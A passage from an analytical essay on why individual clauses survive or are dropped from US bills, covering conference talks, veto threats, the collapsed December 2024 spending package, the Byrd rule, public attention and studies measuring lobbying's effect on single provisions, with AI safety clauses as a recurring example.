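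Ryan Vander Wielen shifted attention from the chambers to the conferees, using members' voting records to estimate their positions. In a 2010 article, he concluded that conferees do influence the policy that emerges. In a 2011 article, he and Steven Smith found that the delegations lean toward the majority party.

None of these studies measures how often conferees delete individual clauses. Fenno came closest, because an agency's budget is a single item, but negotiators can split the difference on a budget far more easily than on a duty to report accidents. The Senate wins more often, but that doesn't help much in predicting whether a clause survives if the Senate added it in return for a vote and never meant to defend it.

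### The White House

The president can't delete a clause from a bill. In 1996 Congress gave presidents a limited power to cancel individual spending items, but the Supreme Court struck it down in 1998. The White House can still threaten to veto the whole bill over one provision, usually in a written statement of its position sent to Congress before a floor vote.

The strongest evidence on single clauses comes from research on veto threats. In a 2016 article, Hans Hassell and Samuel Kernell found that a veto threat aimed at a rider on an annual spending bill often leads Congress to drop or soften the rider. They looked at contested riders, so their results provide little evidence about clauses that no president noticed.

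Agencies can object before the White House does, and a sponsor usually has a better chance of satisfying an agency than of overcoming a veto threat. An agency that dislikes a deadline may accept a later one. A sponsor can also try to get the agency to request the clause itself, which makes a later objection from the administration less likely.

### The final text, and the package that collapsed in December 2024

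Party leaders decide what goes into the last version of a spending package, a job one Senate leadership aide described as planning "how to win in the 11th hour". They need 218 votes in the House, usually 60 in the Senate, and the president's signature. Reynolds and Hanson's interviewees said that the list of possible additions "could be endless" and that leaders look for a reason to include each one, such as a deadline, a sponsor facing re-election or the failure of every other route.

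The events of December 2024 show how little that planning can help. Government funding was due to run out on Friday, December 20. On the night of Tuesday, December 17, congressional leaders released a continuing resolution, a stopgap bill that keeps agencies running at roughly current spending levels. Speaker Mike Johnson had negotiated it with Democrats, and it was more than 1,500 pages long.

Axios' *Congress slips AI, China competition bills into CR* (2024) lists the technology measures in the package. The TAKE IT DOWN Act would have required online platforms to remove certain deepfake pornography within 48 hours of a victim's request. The package also contained the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, on American investment in China. Other clauses covered chip supply chains, telecommunications network security and a task force on 6G mobile networks. The package would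 also have renewed the legal authority of the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, for the first time since 1992 according to the law firm Wiley's *Year-End Congressional Action*.

The package also had a pandemic section. The Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act of 2006 set up the main federal programs for responding to health emergencies, including an agency that develops vaccines and drugs against threats such as anthrax and Ebola. Its framework had expired in September 2023. Global Health Technologies Coalition's *Twenty years of PAHPA* describes how a bipartisan health package containing the renewal became part of the year-end deal.

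The bill did not include broader AI rules. Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer had said the week before that he and Johnson had agreed to finish AI legislation by the end of the year, but Senate Republicans walked away from the talks after the November elections. Sponsors of two children's online safety bills also failed to get them attached, despite overwhelming support in the Senate.

On Wednesday, Elon Musk, an adviser to President-elect Trump, attacked the package as one of the worst bills ever written. Trump joined in and threatened Republicans who voted for it, and Johnson abandoned it (Ma 2024, *The spending bill that averted a shutdown shrank*). On Thursday the House rejected a version of just over 100 pages by 235 votes to 174, after a group of conservative Republicans objected to Trump's demand for a change to the debt limit. A third version, without the debt-limit change, passed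 the House on Friday by 366 to 34 (Communications Daily 2024, *House Approves Revised CR Proposal; Telecom Bills Not Restored*). The Senate approved it by 85 to 11, according to the lobbying firm Brownstein's *Shutdown Averted* (2024).

Thursday's version had already dropped the technology clauses, as Axios' *Tech measures are not in the new CR* (2024) noted, and nobody restored them on Friday. They could not be restored on the floor because Representative Tom Cole moved to pass the bill under suspension of the rules (Congressional Record, 2024), a procedure that allows no amendments and requires a two-thirds majority.

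The bill that passed still included $110 billion in aid for disaster victims and farmers, an extension of farm programs, and short extensions of several health programs. Most of these provisions paid for something urgent or kept an existing program from lapsing. The rest of the package, including new rules for drug-price middlemen, limits on hidden ticket fees, and money for childhood cancer research, was dropped along with the technology clauses.

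According to ASTHO's *December* (2024), an update from the association of state health officials, Congress extended some of the pandemic preparedness law's authorities until the end of March 2025 but did not renew its grant programs for hospitals and health departments. In April 2025 the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) reported that a few of the authorities now ran until September and that the full renewal had stalled. This happened despite the record of the agency for vaccines and drugs, which the center credits with helping 95 products win approval.

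Leaders needed a much shorter bill in two days, and they could drop the technology clauses without shutting down the government. The clauses' sponsors had already won the consent they would need in a normal year. Money doesn't explain the cuts, because the first two versions of the bill would have cost roughly the same, as Stein, Romm and Gilbert (2024) reported in the *Washington Post*. Musk complained about the package as a whole. Representative Rosa DeLauro, the senior Democrat on the House Appropriations Committee, questioned his role at the time, but the cuts can be explained without assuming that anyone singled out the technology clauses.

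Some of the dropped measures soon advanced on their own. That same night, the Senate separately passed a bill giving the city of Washington more control over a football stadium site. The TAKE IT DOWN Act became law on May 19, 2025, five months after the collapse (AGORA's *TAKE IT DOWN Act (2025)* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws). The outbound-investment limits did not become law until the defense act that December.

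### Reconciliation bills and state legislatures

Two other settings limit a bill's content more strictly. One is budget reconciliation, where the Byrd rule lets any senator object to a provision as extraneous. A provision is extraneous if, for instance, it changes neither spending nor revenue, or if its budget effect is merely incidental to its policy purpose. The Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan adviser, hears both parties' arguments, usually before the bill reaches the floor. If the objection succeeds, the provision is removed and the rest of the bill goes ahead. Keeping the provision despite an objection takes sixty votes.

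The rule can therefore remove a single clause even if a majority supports it. In 2021 the parliamentarian advised that raising the minimum wage to $15 an hour didn't qualify, even though it would have affected the federal budget. A plain requirement that AI companies report accidents would almost certainly fail too. Sponsors can try to tie a policy to federal money, as senators did with the 2025 ban on state AI laws.

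A state court can remove a clause years after the governor signs it. More than forty state constitutions limit each bill to one subject. In 1999 the Illinois Supreme Court struck down an entire 1994 anti-crime law because it contained unrelated provisions. California's supreme court warned legislators in 1987 that "fiscal affairs" was too broad to be the single subject of a long bill accompanying the budget. New York's constitution limits only private and local bills to one subject, so legislators there are much freer to put an AI clause in a broad bill.

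Courts in many states read "subject" generously, so a law with many provisions on AI would probably survive a single-subject challenge. An AI clause in a bill about something else is at greater risk. If a court voids the whole law, a valid clause can be struck down because of provisions its sponsor never saw.

### How the odds multiply

Many clauses can be removed even when each checkpoint lets most of them through. Suppose a clause is already in the committee's draft and must still get past five checkpoints: other committees, the floor, the House–Senate talks, the White House and the final text. If 90 percent of the clauses that reach each checkpoint get past it (an invented figure), only about 59 percent (0.9⁵) get past all five.

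Now give the clause one committed opponent, such as the chair of another committee, who cuts its chance at that checkpoint to 30 percent.

| Invented case | Chance of becoming law |
|---|---|
| 90 percent at all five checkpoints | 59% |
| One opponent: 30 percent at one checkpoint, 90 percent at the other four | 20% |
| Same opponent, and the other four checkpoints become certain | 30% |
| Sponsor wins the opponent over halfway, to 60 percent, with 90 percent at the other four | 39% |

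The sponsor gains more from a partial deal with the opponent than from perfect success everywhere else. That could mean accepting a later deadline or a narrower definition to get the chair's signature, which is also how a clause survives in a weaker form.

Multiplying the rates is valid only if each rate covers just the clauses that got past the earlier checkpoints. The same people often appear at more than one checkpoint, which changes the later rates. An Armed Services chair who wrote a clause into the draft will probably defend it in the House–Senate talks, so its chance of surviving them may be well above 90 percent, but a chair who accepted the clause reluctantly may trade it away.

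Clauses also differ widely from the average. If 590 of 1,000 clauses have no opponents and all become law, while the other 410 have determined opponents and all fail, the survival rate is 59 percent, but no clause has a 59 percent chance of surviving. A sponsor who applies the average to a contested clause will be far too optimistic.

Sponsors can also try again. A clause with a 20 percent chance of passing each year has a 36 percent chance of passing at least once in two years and a 49 percent chance in three. These figures assume that each year's outcome is independent of earlier ones, so they are too high if the same opponent still chairs the committee.

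## Does low public attention protect a clause or doom it?

A clause with one committed opponent has poor odds, so its sponsor may hope the opponent never notices it. Research on lobbying partly supports this hope, since organised groups do better when voters aren't paying attention. But proposals also fail because nobody in Congress spends time on them. These findings are compatible because the first concerns voters' attention and the second legislators'.

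### Why quiet might help

The best-known argument that low public attention helps comes from the political scientist Pepper Culpepper, in a study of company law. *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2010) compares France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands, which have very different rules on hostile takeovers, where a buyer takes control of a company against its managers' wishes. Culpepper interviewed participants in the disputes and traced how each country arrived at its rules. In all four, the managers of large firms got the rules they favoured, often against substantial political opposition. The party in power did not explain the differences between the countries' rules.

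Culpepper defines salience as an issue's importance to the average voter, relative to other issues. When salience is low, he argues, managers win because they lobby well and because legislators and reporters defer to their expertise, and much less because of campaign donations. Managers also sit on the committees that write the rules. Understanding Society's *Quiet politics* (2011), a review of his book, retells the story of a Dutch committee that wrote a voluntary code of corporate governance in 1997. A former chief executive chaired it, trade unions had no seat, and companies largely ignored its forty recommendations. Managers still kept their defences against takeovers, which mattered most to them.

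Business lobbies lose much of this advantage once voters care. Conflicts of interest at accounting firms drew little attention until the energy company Enron collapsed, which gave politicians a reason to act and business reporters a reason to learn the details. But Culpepper's evidence comes mostly from case histories in one area of law, and he explains whole national systems of rules, so his work is only weak evidence about whether a single clause survives.

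Mark Smith's *American Business and Political Power* offers evidence on issues that attract public attention. Smith studied American lawmaking since the Second World War through the positions of the US Chamber of Commerce, whose members include large and small firms in many industries. His study covered well over two thousand issues, according to the journal American Affairs. Businesses tended to lose, even when they were united, unless public opinion was on their side. Smith argues that this is because voters notice the issues that unite businesses, such as tax rates, air pollution and product liability.

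This is compatible with Culpepper because the Chamber can take a strong position only where its members agree, so Smith's issues leave out most narrow clauses that help one industry or hurt another. Lobbyists spend much of their time on such clauses. Baumgartner and Leech (2001) cite a study of agricultural lobbying in which 92 percent of 402 issues affected only a specific commodity, product or stage of food production. Most groups in that study concentrated on narrow issues and tried to avoid conflict. Amy McKay's *Stealth Lobbying, Stealth Contributions, and the Affordable Care Act* (2022) argues that lobbyists do best with such text, which the public doesn't notice.

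### Why quiet might hurt

In *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues set out to study ordinary lobbying as well as the famous fights. They drew a sample of organisations from lobbying disclosure reports, giving busier organisations a higher chance of selection. They asked a lobbyist from each to name the federal issue he or she had dealt with most recently, which produced 98 issues. The team interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002 and followed each issue for about four years.

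Policy was unchanged on 68 of the 98 issues after two years and on 58 after four. On the 40 issues where it had changed by then, the change was modest on 13 and significant on 27. A writer for the Progressive Policy Institute calls 40 percent an astonishing success rate, given how hard it is to get anything done in Washington. The sample somewhat favours success, since lobbyists don't spend much time on hopeless causes.

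Many of the lobbyists blamed a lack of attention. An industry association wanted faster tax write-offs for computers, but its lobbyist complained that only two tax bills were getting serious attention, and those affected many more people. The book calls each group of allies a "side". A third of the sides seeking change said that a lack of attention or support had hurt them, compared with 17 percent of those defending existing policy. About a quarter of the sides seeking change had no active opponent. Baumgartner and colleagues consider the absence of opposition a good predictor of failure, because potential opponents can do nothing until a proposal starts to advance.

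A clause in a draft bill has already attracted some attention, but it needs more at the final stage, when negotiators lose nothing by dropping a clause that nobody in the room asks for.

The interviews make inattention look more harmful than the statistics do. In the book's model of sides seeking change, those that complained of inattention did slightly better than the others, though the difference could be chance. The complaint may also be an unreliable measure of inattention, because a lobbyist whose proposal has stalled may prefer to blame a busy Congress rather than a weak case.

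The researchers also built an index of attention to each issue from newspaper stories, television segments, floor speeches and other activity. Their counts give the following rates of change after four years.

| Attention from press and Congress | Issues | Issues with policy change | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 29 | 9 | 31% |
| Moderate | 35 | 12 | 34% |
| High | 27 | 15 | 56% |
| Very high | 7 | 4 | 57% |

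The share of issues with change rises with attention, whereas it should fall if obscurity protected proposals. Baumgartner and colleagues tested the full set of outcomes against the four levels of attention and found no statistically significant relationship (p = 0.15). Merging the four levels into two groups gives change on 21 of 64 lower-attention issues and 19 of 34 higher-attention ones. A simple test on those two groups gives p = 0.03, but it is easy to get such a result by choosing the groups after seeing the data.

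Even a real difference would not prove that attention helps, because reporters and legislators give more attention to proposals that are likely to pass. Three of the four most prominent issues on which policy changed were major presidential initiatives. The table also tracks whole issues, such as health coverage for the uninsured, which can involve dozens of clauses, and it can't show which of those clauses survived.

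### Three audiences for one clause

A lobbyist who calls a clause "obscure" may mean that voters, negotiators or the firms that would bear its cost haven't noticed it.

Voters can punish a legislator for the wrong choice, but they can follow only a few issues at a time. Culpepper (2021), in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, argues that voters therefore influence only a small number of the decisions that matter for governing an economy. People with fewer resources can win by drawing press coverage to an issue, since politicians respond when they think voters are paying attention.

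Negotiators may ignore a subject that newspapers cover heavily. Around 2000, civil rights groups got a great deal of press coverage for research on racial disparities in criminal justice, including a report on racial profiling called "Driving While Black". But nobody introduced a major bill in Congress, and opponents of reform didn't need to organise.

The firms that would bear a clause's cost are the most likely to notice it. Across the 98 issues, Baumgartner and colleagues found no case in which an advocate of existing policy did nothing and was then surprised by a change. They drew their sample from organisations that already employed lobbyists, so a small company without one could still be surprised. But a sponsor shouldn't plan on hiding an expensive duty from a large industry.

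The three kinds of attention help explain why low public attention has such different effects. When voters aren't watching, a legislator can do a favour for an organised group without losing votes for it at the next election. This holds whether the group wants a clause added or removed, and the group need not be a business. Culpepper accepts, from research on Denmark, that powerful trade unions also gain from deals made out of public view. Morgan and Ibsen (2021), in *Quiet Politics and the power of business*, describe how union members voted down some of those deals after the press and critics inside the unions showed them who would lose.

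Suppose a defense bill contains two clauses about the same safety problem. The first orders an agency to report to Congress on the problem. That clause costs companies little, so none of them asks for its removal, and a little support from one committee may be enough to keep it. The second requires manufacturers to test every product for the problem before sale. The manufacturers will read the draft, estimate the cost and ask the negotiators to remove the clause. The people it would protect are scattered, and most don't know about it, so a negotiator can drop it without losing a vote and may get something else in return.

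Low voter attention helps procedural clauses survive but makes costly safety duties easy to remove. This is an inference from Culpepper's theory and the lobbying interviews. If it is right, expensive duties will survive without public attention only when an organised group wants them as much as the industry wants them gone.

Two safety measures in Baumgartner and colleagues' sample fit the prediction, though neither was a clause in a larger bill. The Environmental Protection Agency cut the sulfur allowed in gasoline by 90 percent, which refiners expected to bankrupt many small refineries in the West. The refiners lost despite support from the Western Governors' Association. Car makers had joined environmental groups in backing the cut, and there was strong evidence that cleaner fuel would reduce emissions more than redesigned engines. Congress passed a law requiring rules to reduce needle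 injuries in hospitals, with no votes against it in either chamber. A safety duty can succeed with little publicity if the industry is divided or the evidence is hard for opponents to dispute.

### Defenders and opponents

A committed defender has a say in the decision and would give something up to keep the measure. A committed opponent also has a say and would give something up to remove it. The examples of the four combinations below come from Baumgartner and colleagues' study.

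| | Committed opponent | No committed opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Committed defender | Generic AIDS drugs for Africa: Congress dropped the clause from a trade bill, and the president put it into effect by executive order | Hearing tests for infants: Congress funded a small program of state grants in 1999 |
| No committed defender | Collective bargaining for doctors: the bill passed the House, and no senator would sponsor it | Faster tax write-offs for computers: the proposal was stuck for lack of attention when its lobbyist was interviewed |

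The AIDS clause would have let manufacturers produce generic AIDS drugs for Africa without paying a licensing fee to the original maker. The drug industry's trade association opposed it. Several citizen groups supported it, including ACT UP, a protest group with no lobbyists. The industry's side had more resources, but the clause's supporters included President Clinton. When Congress dropped the clause from a trade bill that was likely to pass, he could act without Congress, which few defenders of a clause can do.

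Supporters of hearing tests had wanted standard health insurance to cover the tests. They instead got 22 grants to states, worth roughly $150,000 each, and hoped to build on them. Baumgartner and colleagues mention no organised opponent of the grants. The smaller request may have been easier to pass because it placed no duty on insurers.

The doctors' bill had a determined champion in the House, Representative Tom Campbell, who persuaded the leadership to schedule a vote. Insurers and business groups opposed the bill and the Republican leadership disliked it, but it passed by 276 to 136. Campbell was running for the Senate against Dianne Feinstein, and Senate Democrats reportedly didn't want to give him a success to campaign on. No senator was willing to introduce a companion bill, so the bill went no further despite its large House majority.

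The computer proposal had a lobbyist, but the lobbyist couldn't get legislators involved. The association named no real opponents and cited only two obstacles, the difficulty of passing any tax bill and the cost to the Treasury. A committee leader who took an interest might easily attach a proposal like this to a bill, but it might also be easily dropped if money ran short.

Only the AIDS measure was clearly a clause that negotiators removed from a larger bill. Good examples of clauses with no defender are hard to find, because reporters and scholars have little to write about when nobody fights for a clause. The table shows that each situation occurs, but not how common it is or how often it ends in failure.

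Who the opponent is also matters. In Baumgartner and colleagues' model, with other factors held at typical values, sides seeking change had a 24 percent chance of getting some within two years when the administration was not defending existing policy, and a 6 percent chance when it was. Opposition from organised interests had no clear effect in the same model, which seems to count against the prediction about costly duties. But opponents tend to mobilise against proposals that are already making progress, and if they mostly fight the strongest ones, the model will understate the harm they do. The study also measured whether policy changed at all, so a law that passed after losing its most expensive clause would still count as change.

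### When publicity changed the outcome

In the late 1990s Congress came close to permanently banning taxes on internet sales. Few people outside the industry were paying attention, and online retailers seemed about to win. Then ordinary shops and state and county governments realised how much they stood to lose and formed a coalition, and Congress passed only a temporary ban. The attention that mattered most came from organised groups that would have lost money under the ban. States later objected in a similar way to a federal ban on their AI laws.

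Wider publicity can defeat a united business lobby. After the airline Swissair collapsed in 2001, Swiss voters learned how much the managers of failing companies had been paid. Campaigners launched a popular initiative on executive pay in 2006, and 67.9 percent of voters approved it in March 2013 despite opposition from business groups.

Business can also win in public. When Swiss voters considered an increase in inheritance tax, companies warned that investment would leave the country, and the proposal lost heavily. Morgan and Ibsen also discuss a campaign by German banks against stricter European rules on how much capital banks must hold. The banks deliberately drew attention to this technical subject and persuaded other firms and trade unions that the rules would make it harder for small companies to borrow. The European Union loosened the rules. A referendum gives voters a much more direct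 say than a clause in a spending bill does, but the two cases suggest that publicity favours whichever side can explain to the wider public what they stand to lose, and that may not be the side that wants safety rules.

Supporters of a new benefit can also use publicity. AARP, the large American lobby for older people, had the money to run television commercials about the lack of prescription drug coverage in Medicare, the federal health program for older Americans. Baumgartner and colleagues count its advocacy among the reasons Congress added the coverage in 2003. The sponsor of a small technical clause usually has neither AARP's budget nor a benefit that viewers would recognise as their own.

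Scandals can bring public attention without effort from a clause's supporters. In *Populism Is Democracy's Way of the People Telling Elites to 'Listen Harder'*, a European Center for Populism Studies interview, Culpepper compares scandals to earthquakes that suddenly make obscure issues matter to voters. Reform still depends on people who can turn the outrage into rules. A clause therefore needs a defender who has the text ready and a bill to put it in before attention moves on.

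### The missing study

No published study appears to have measured how a clause's chance of survival varies with the public attention it gets. Baumgartner and colleagues come closest, but they followed issues rather than clauses. Krutz found that prominent bills were less likely to be attached to omnibus bills, but that finding doesn't show which clauses negotiators later remove.

A useful study would compare the House and Senate versions of several large bills with the final laws, clause by clause. The lawyers judging whether each clause survived, was weakened or disappeared should not know how much attention it received.

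Researchers should measure attention from voters, negotiators and firms separately. For voters, they could count news stories that mention the clause and look for polls on its subject. For negotiators, they could use committee debates, letters from members and interviews with staff. For firms, they could search lobbying disclosures and trade association letters for the section or its subject. All of these measures should cover only the period before final negotiations begin. Otherwise, if a clause drew attention because negotiators cut it, researchers could wrongly conclude that the attention led to the cut.

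The researchers would also have to record what each clause would cost and who would pay, because a simple average could hide large effects. In an invented example, low public attention raises the survival rate of cheap procedural clauses from 70 to 90 percent and lowers that of costly duties from 50 to 30 percent. If a bill has equal numbers of each, the average is 60 percent at either level of attention, and researchers who pooled them would find that attention made no difference.

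Such a study would need about 290 clauses in each group to distinguish a survival rate of 80 percent from one of 70 percent, with the usual 5 percent significance level and an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. It would need more if clauses in the same bill tend to survive or fail together, as they did when the December 2024 package collapsed. Testing the prediction about costly safety duties would require several hundred clauses that impose such duties, which probably means covering many years of bills.

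## What does lobbying on a single clause achieve?

Nobody seems to have measured public attention to individual clauses, but a few researchers have measured lobbying on them. In *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, Kang (2015) followed 538 energy proposals through the 2007–08 Congress. She estimated that lobbying changed a proposal's chance of becoming law by only about 0.05 percentage points on average, but that energy companies still earned a return of more than 130 percent on their lobbying spending. Both estimates depend on a model of how companies decide to lobby.

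### Following the clause instead of the bill

Studies of lobbying usually look at whole bills or floor votes, so they miss a clause that fails in one bill and passes in another. Kang gives the example of a 2008 domestic energy bill that would have allowed offshore gas drilling and extended a tax credit for solar power. The bill failed, but Congress put the solar credit into that year's rescue of the financial industry. A researcher who tracked only the energy bill would wrongly record a defeat for solar companies.

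Proposals often move between bills like this. Only 5 of the 445 bills in Kang's data became law (1.1 percent), while 45 of the 538 proposals did (8.4 percent). According to Kang's slides on the paper, 89 percent of the enacted proposals also appeared in bills that failed. When she analysed whole bills instead of proposals, the estimated effect of lobbying more than doubled, and the estimated value of a bill to each industry fell by at least three-quarters. Analysing whole bills leaves out the money that companies spent on the same proposal in other bills.

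To find the proposals, Kang searched section titles in more than 11,000 bills for over 500 energy-related words, then read the results and kept the sections that regulate or subsidise energy companies. Software scored the similarity of each pair of sections from 0 (no words in common) to 1 (the same words in the same proportions). She grouped similar sections, then merged different versions of a proposal if they dealt with the same issue and helped or hurt the same industries. A one-year and a three-year extension of a tax credit therefore count as one proposal, so lobbyists who sought three years and got one aren't recorded as failing. But a watered-down clause can also count as a success, as it can in the counts of hitchhiker bills.

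### The lobbying game

American lobbyists must report their total spending and the bills they worked on, but not how much they spent on each bill. Kang sorted 42 large energy companies and trade associations into four coalitions (coal, oil and gas, nuclear, and renewables) and treated each coalition as a single player. If any member listed a bill, she counted the coalition as having lobbied on every energy proposal in that bill.

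Comparing enactment rates alone would give a misleading picture of what lobbying achieves. Congress enacted none of the 78 proposals that no coalition lobbied on, 8 percent of those with lobbying only in favour, and 14 percent of those with lobbying on both sides. The last rate is higher because opponents are less likely to lobby against a proposal that already looks likely to fail, so those they oppose tend to have better odds from the start. Kang therefore had to model the decision to lobby as well as the effect of lobbying.

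In her model, each proposal has a starting chance of becoming law without any lobbying, written π, and a dollar value to each coalition, which may be negative. The coalitions know all these figures. They first decide, at the same time, whether to lobby, and those that do pay a fixed cost. Then, knowing who has joined in, they decide how much to spend. The final chance of enactment is

p = (π + F) / (1 + F + A)

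where F measures the supporters' effort and A the opponents'. To get F, the model raises each supporter's spending to a power γ, adds up the results and multiplies the total by a constant. It calculates A in the same way, with a different constant. If nobody lobbies, F and A are both zero and p equals π.

Kang could observe which proposals passed, which coalitions lobbied on each, and what each coalition spent in total. She looked for the values of γ, the two constants and the other unknowns that best reproduced all three. To divide each coalition's total among proposals, she assumed the coalition keeps spending on a proposal until the last dollar raises its expected gain by one dollar.

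The estimate of γ is 0.29, so doubling spending increases its effect by only about 22 percent. Across the proposals that at least one coalition lobbied on, lobbying changed the chance of enactment by 0.054 percentage points on average (95 percent confidence interval 0.021 to 0.415).

In a book review for the Independent Institute, Michael Munger compares lobbying to a tug of war in which both sides strain and the rope hardly moves. Kang's estimates support only part of this. On the 167 proposals where both sides lobbied, about 20 percent of the effect cancelled out. Lobbying has a small effect mostly because money achieves little even when nobody lobbies on the other side.

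The table applies Kang's formula and estimates to a proposal that starts with an 8 percent chance of enactment, close to the average, and has one coalition lobbying on it.

| Spending by the coalition | Rise in chance if it supports | Fall in chance if it opposes |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 0.005 points | 0.010 points |
| $66,000 | 0.015 points | 0.032 points |
| $3 million | 0.046 points | 0.095 points |

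Opponents get about twice as much for their money here, and the gap widens for proposals that start with better odds. Kang relates this to the many points at which a proposal can be stopped. But she infers the opponents' strength partly from their lobbying against even proposals unlikely to pass, which makes sense in the model only if their money works well. The difference between the two sides may disappear with a different formula for the chance of enactment.

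### How a tiny shift pays

Suppose a tax clause is worth $500 million to an industry, and lobbying raises its chance of passing by 0.05 percentage points. The expected gain is 0.0005 × $500 million, or $250,000. If the lobbying cost $100,000, the expected profit is $150,000, a return of 150 percent, even though the clause will almost certainly fail.

Kang's figures for coal are similar. The average proposal was worth an estimated $802 million to the coal coalition, which spent about $292,000 on each proposal it lobbied on. A shift of 0.036 percentage points on the average proposal would cover that cost, and a shift of about 0.09 points would produce coal's average return of 146 percent. The second figure is higher than the headline 0.054 points because Kang calculated a return for each proposal before averaging and counted only the coalition's own effect. Returns for the four coalitions ranged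 from 137 to 152 percent.

In *Lobbying can have a small effect on policy enactment*, a summary for general readers, Kang (2015) estimates that the proposals were worth over $400 billion in total to major oil companies. Those companies spent $160 million on lobbying during the same two years, so an average shift of 0.04 percentage points in the chance of enactment would have covered that cost.

These profits are inferred from a model rather than observed. The model assumes that companies lobby until the last dollar returns one dollar and that each dollar achieves less than the one before, so the earlier dollars must have returned more. With γ at 0.29, a coalition gets back roughly $3.50 for each dollar, before accounting for the fixed cost of starting to lobby and the reactions of its rivals. If companies also lobby out of habit, or to show their members that they are busy, the true return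 is lower. Kang could only partly check the dollar values. The 27 proposals that openly authorised federal money, most of it for renewable energy, averaged $736 million, while her model valued a typical proposal aimed at the renewables coalition at $770 million.

A group that lobbies for a safety clause earns no money if the clause passes, so it has to fund its lobbying from other sources. Environmental groups spent $35 million in the two years, about 6 percent of what the energy sector spent, so Kang left them out of the game.

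She also recorded whether pollsters had asked the public about each proposal, as they had for a little over half. The estimated effect is far too imprecise to show whether public attention helped or hurt a proposal.

Persistence rarely turned a failed proposal into law. Of the 493 proposals that failed in 2007–08, 170 came back in some bill during the next four years, and only two became law. Both aimed to prevent oil spills, and Congress passed them in 2010 after the Deepwater Horizon disaster. Only opponents had lobbied on them in 2007–08. A sponsor who assumed that each new attempt had an independent chance of passing would have expected a much better record. The matching may have missed proposals that returned in very different words, however.

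Kang's results apply only to proposals that a member had already put into a bill. Companies may have more influence over which proposals appear at all. She also left out proposals that appeared only in annual spending bills, and warns against applying the results to other subjects or Congresses.

### Why the losers lobbied better on the climate bill

Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode reached a much larger figure in a 2019 article in *Nature Climate Change*. They compared supporters with opponents, but they studied one whole bill, so their work can't show what lobbying does to a single clause. The bill, Waxman–Markey, would have capped American greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits to emit. The House passed it in June 2009, and the Senate gave up on its own version in July 2010. Companies spent more than $700 million lobbying on it, about 14 percent of all federal lobbying spending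 in 2009 and 2010, according to Meng's *Political lobbying and climate policy*.

The study used a prediction market to avoid relying on what companies said about their own interests. In a prediction market, people trade a contract that pays one dollar if an event happens, so a price of 40 cents means traders think the event has roughly a 40 percent chance.

Meng (2014), in *Forecasting the Cost to Firms of Climate Policy using Prediction Markets*, explains how to combine these prices with share prices. Suppose the contract on a climate law falls from 50 to 40 cents on a day when a company's shares rise 0.2 percent more than the wider market's movement would predict. If a ten-point drop in the law's chances raises the company's value by 0.2 percent, the law would lower it by about 2 percent. Prices moved this way in practice. For example, when Senator Lindsey Graham withdrew his support for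 climate legislation in April 2010, shares in the companies that had spent most on lobbying generally rose.

Meng and Rode then compared each company's expected gain or loss with its lobbying spending and put the results into a model of competing lobbyists. EPIC's *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value* reports that lobbying reduced the bill's chance of passing from 55 percent to 42 percent. The expected winners spent more than the expected losers, but the losers' lobbying was more effective. Meng and Rode multiplied the 13-point drop by $467 billion, an estimate of the climate damage the law would have prevented, to get a social cost of about $60 billion.

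The gap between 13 points and Kang's 0.05 arises partly because the two studies looked at different proposals. Most of Kang's never left committee, while Waxman–Markey had about an even chance and attracted far more lobbying money. Extrapolated well beyond her data, Kang's formula predicts a fall of about 2.5 points for a bill that starts with a 55 percent chance and faces one opponent spending $350 million. The rest of the gap must come from differences between the models or something particular to this bill.

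The difference between winners and losers is also less certain than the summaries suggest. Meng's 2014 draft found that lobbying paid off equally for both. The prediction market was thinly traded, so a few traders could move its price, though Meng checked and found no sign that they had distorted the main result. McMahon, in *The Lobbying Against One Bill Cost All Of Us $60 Billion*, reports that the study covers only publicly traded companies, which accounted for about 86 percent of the spending. He adds that the researchers could not be certain how much other events mattered, such as the death of Senator Edward Kennedy, which cost Democrats their sixtieth vote.

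Meng and Rode told the website Carbon Brief that firms that stand to lose from a law may be better at organising, at working out how it would affect them, or at lobbying on related issues, but their data can't distinguish between these explanations (Gabbatiss, 2019, *Lobbying against key US climate regulation 'cost society $60bn', study finds*). They also calculated that giving more free permits to the firms that lobbied against the bill would have weakened the opposition and raised the bill's chances of passing. For a costly safety duty, the equivalent might be public money for the first round of tests.

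### Letters that turned into amendments

In 2009 the chairman of the Senate Finance Committee circulated a draft of the committee's part of the Affordable Care Act. Senators on the committee offered 564 amendments to this draft, known as the Chairman's Mark. The political scientist Amy McKay compared the amendments with the written requests that 866 interest groups had made to the committee. She uses the term "microlegislation" for small pieces of legislative text that serve a narrow interest.

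McKay's *Fundraising for Favors* (2018) compares the groups' letters with the senators' amendments using plagiarism-detection software, which found similar and sometimes identical wording. A shared sentence is strong evidence that one text came from the other, or that both came from an older bill. Such software misses rewritten text, and McKay also used other methods. She traced campaign contributions from the groups and their lobbyists, and the fundraising events they had hosted for senators.

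University of Exeter's *New research shows “stunning influence” of health lobbyists over US politicians* gives the main figures from her 2022 book, *Stealth Lobbying*.

| Outcome for the group | Gave to committee members | Did not give |
|---|---|---|
| Share of its requests in the Chairman's Mark | 41% | 22% |
| Share of its requests in the committee's report | 43% | 26% |
| Predicted chance of getting an amendment it wanted | 26% | 7% |

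Hosting a fundraiser for a senator multiplied the odds that the senator would offer an amendment the group had asked for by at least 3.5. Multiplying the odds by 3.5 would raise a 7 percent chance to about 21 percent.

Most of these amendments were offered but never reached the bill. McKay reports in *The Effect of Lobbyist Fundraising on Legislators* that amendments with a lobby group's support were twice as likely as others to be accepted into the law. That doesn't show that the support caused the difference, since groups may prefer to back amendments that are already likely to succeed.

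Contributions were more closely linked to the amendments than to votes and floor debate, which are more visible to the public. They also mattered more when legislators had no strong preference. McKay (2019), in *Buying Amendments*, argues that a group's money is more likely to work when a single legislator can give the group a private benefit without attracting bad publicity.

A clause that makes AI companies report accidents doesn't fit those conditions well because its benefits go to the public, but an amendment that weakens the clause could fit them very well. It might change one word to narrow the definition of an accident, and only the companies would notice. Nick Allard, a veteran lobbyist, told a reporter for NHPR's *When Lobbyists Literally Write The Bill* (2013) that a lobbyist sometimes wants only two words changed, or a "not" inserted.

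### Citigroup and the swaps clause

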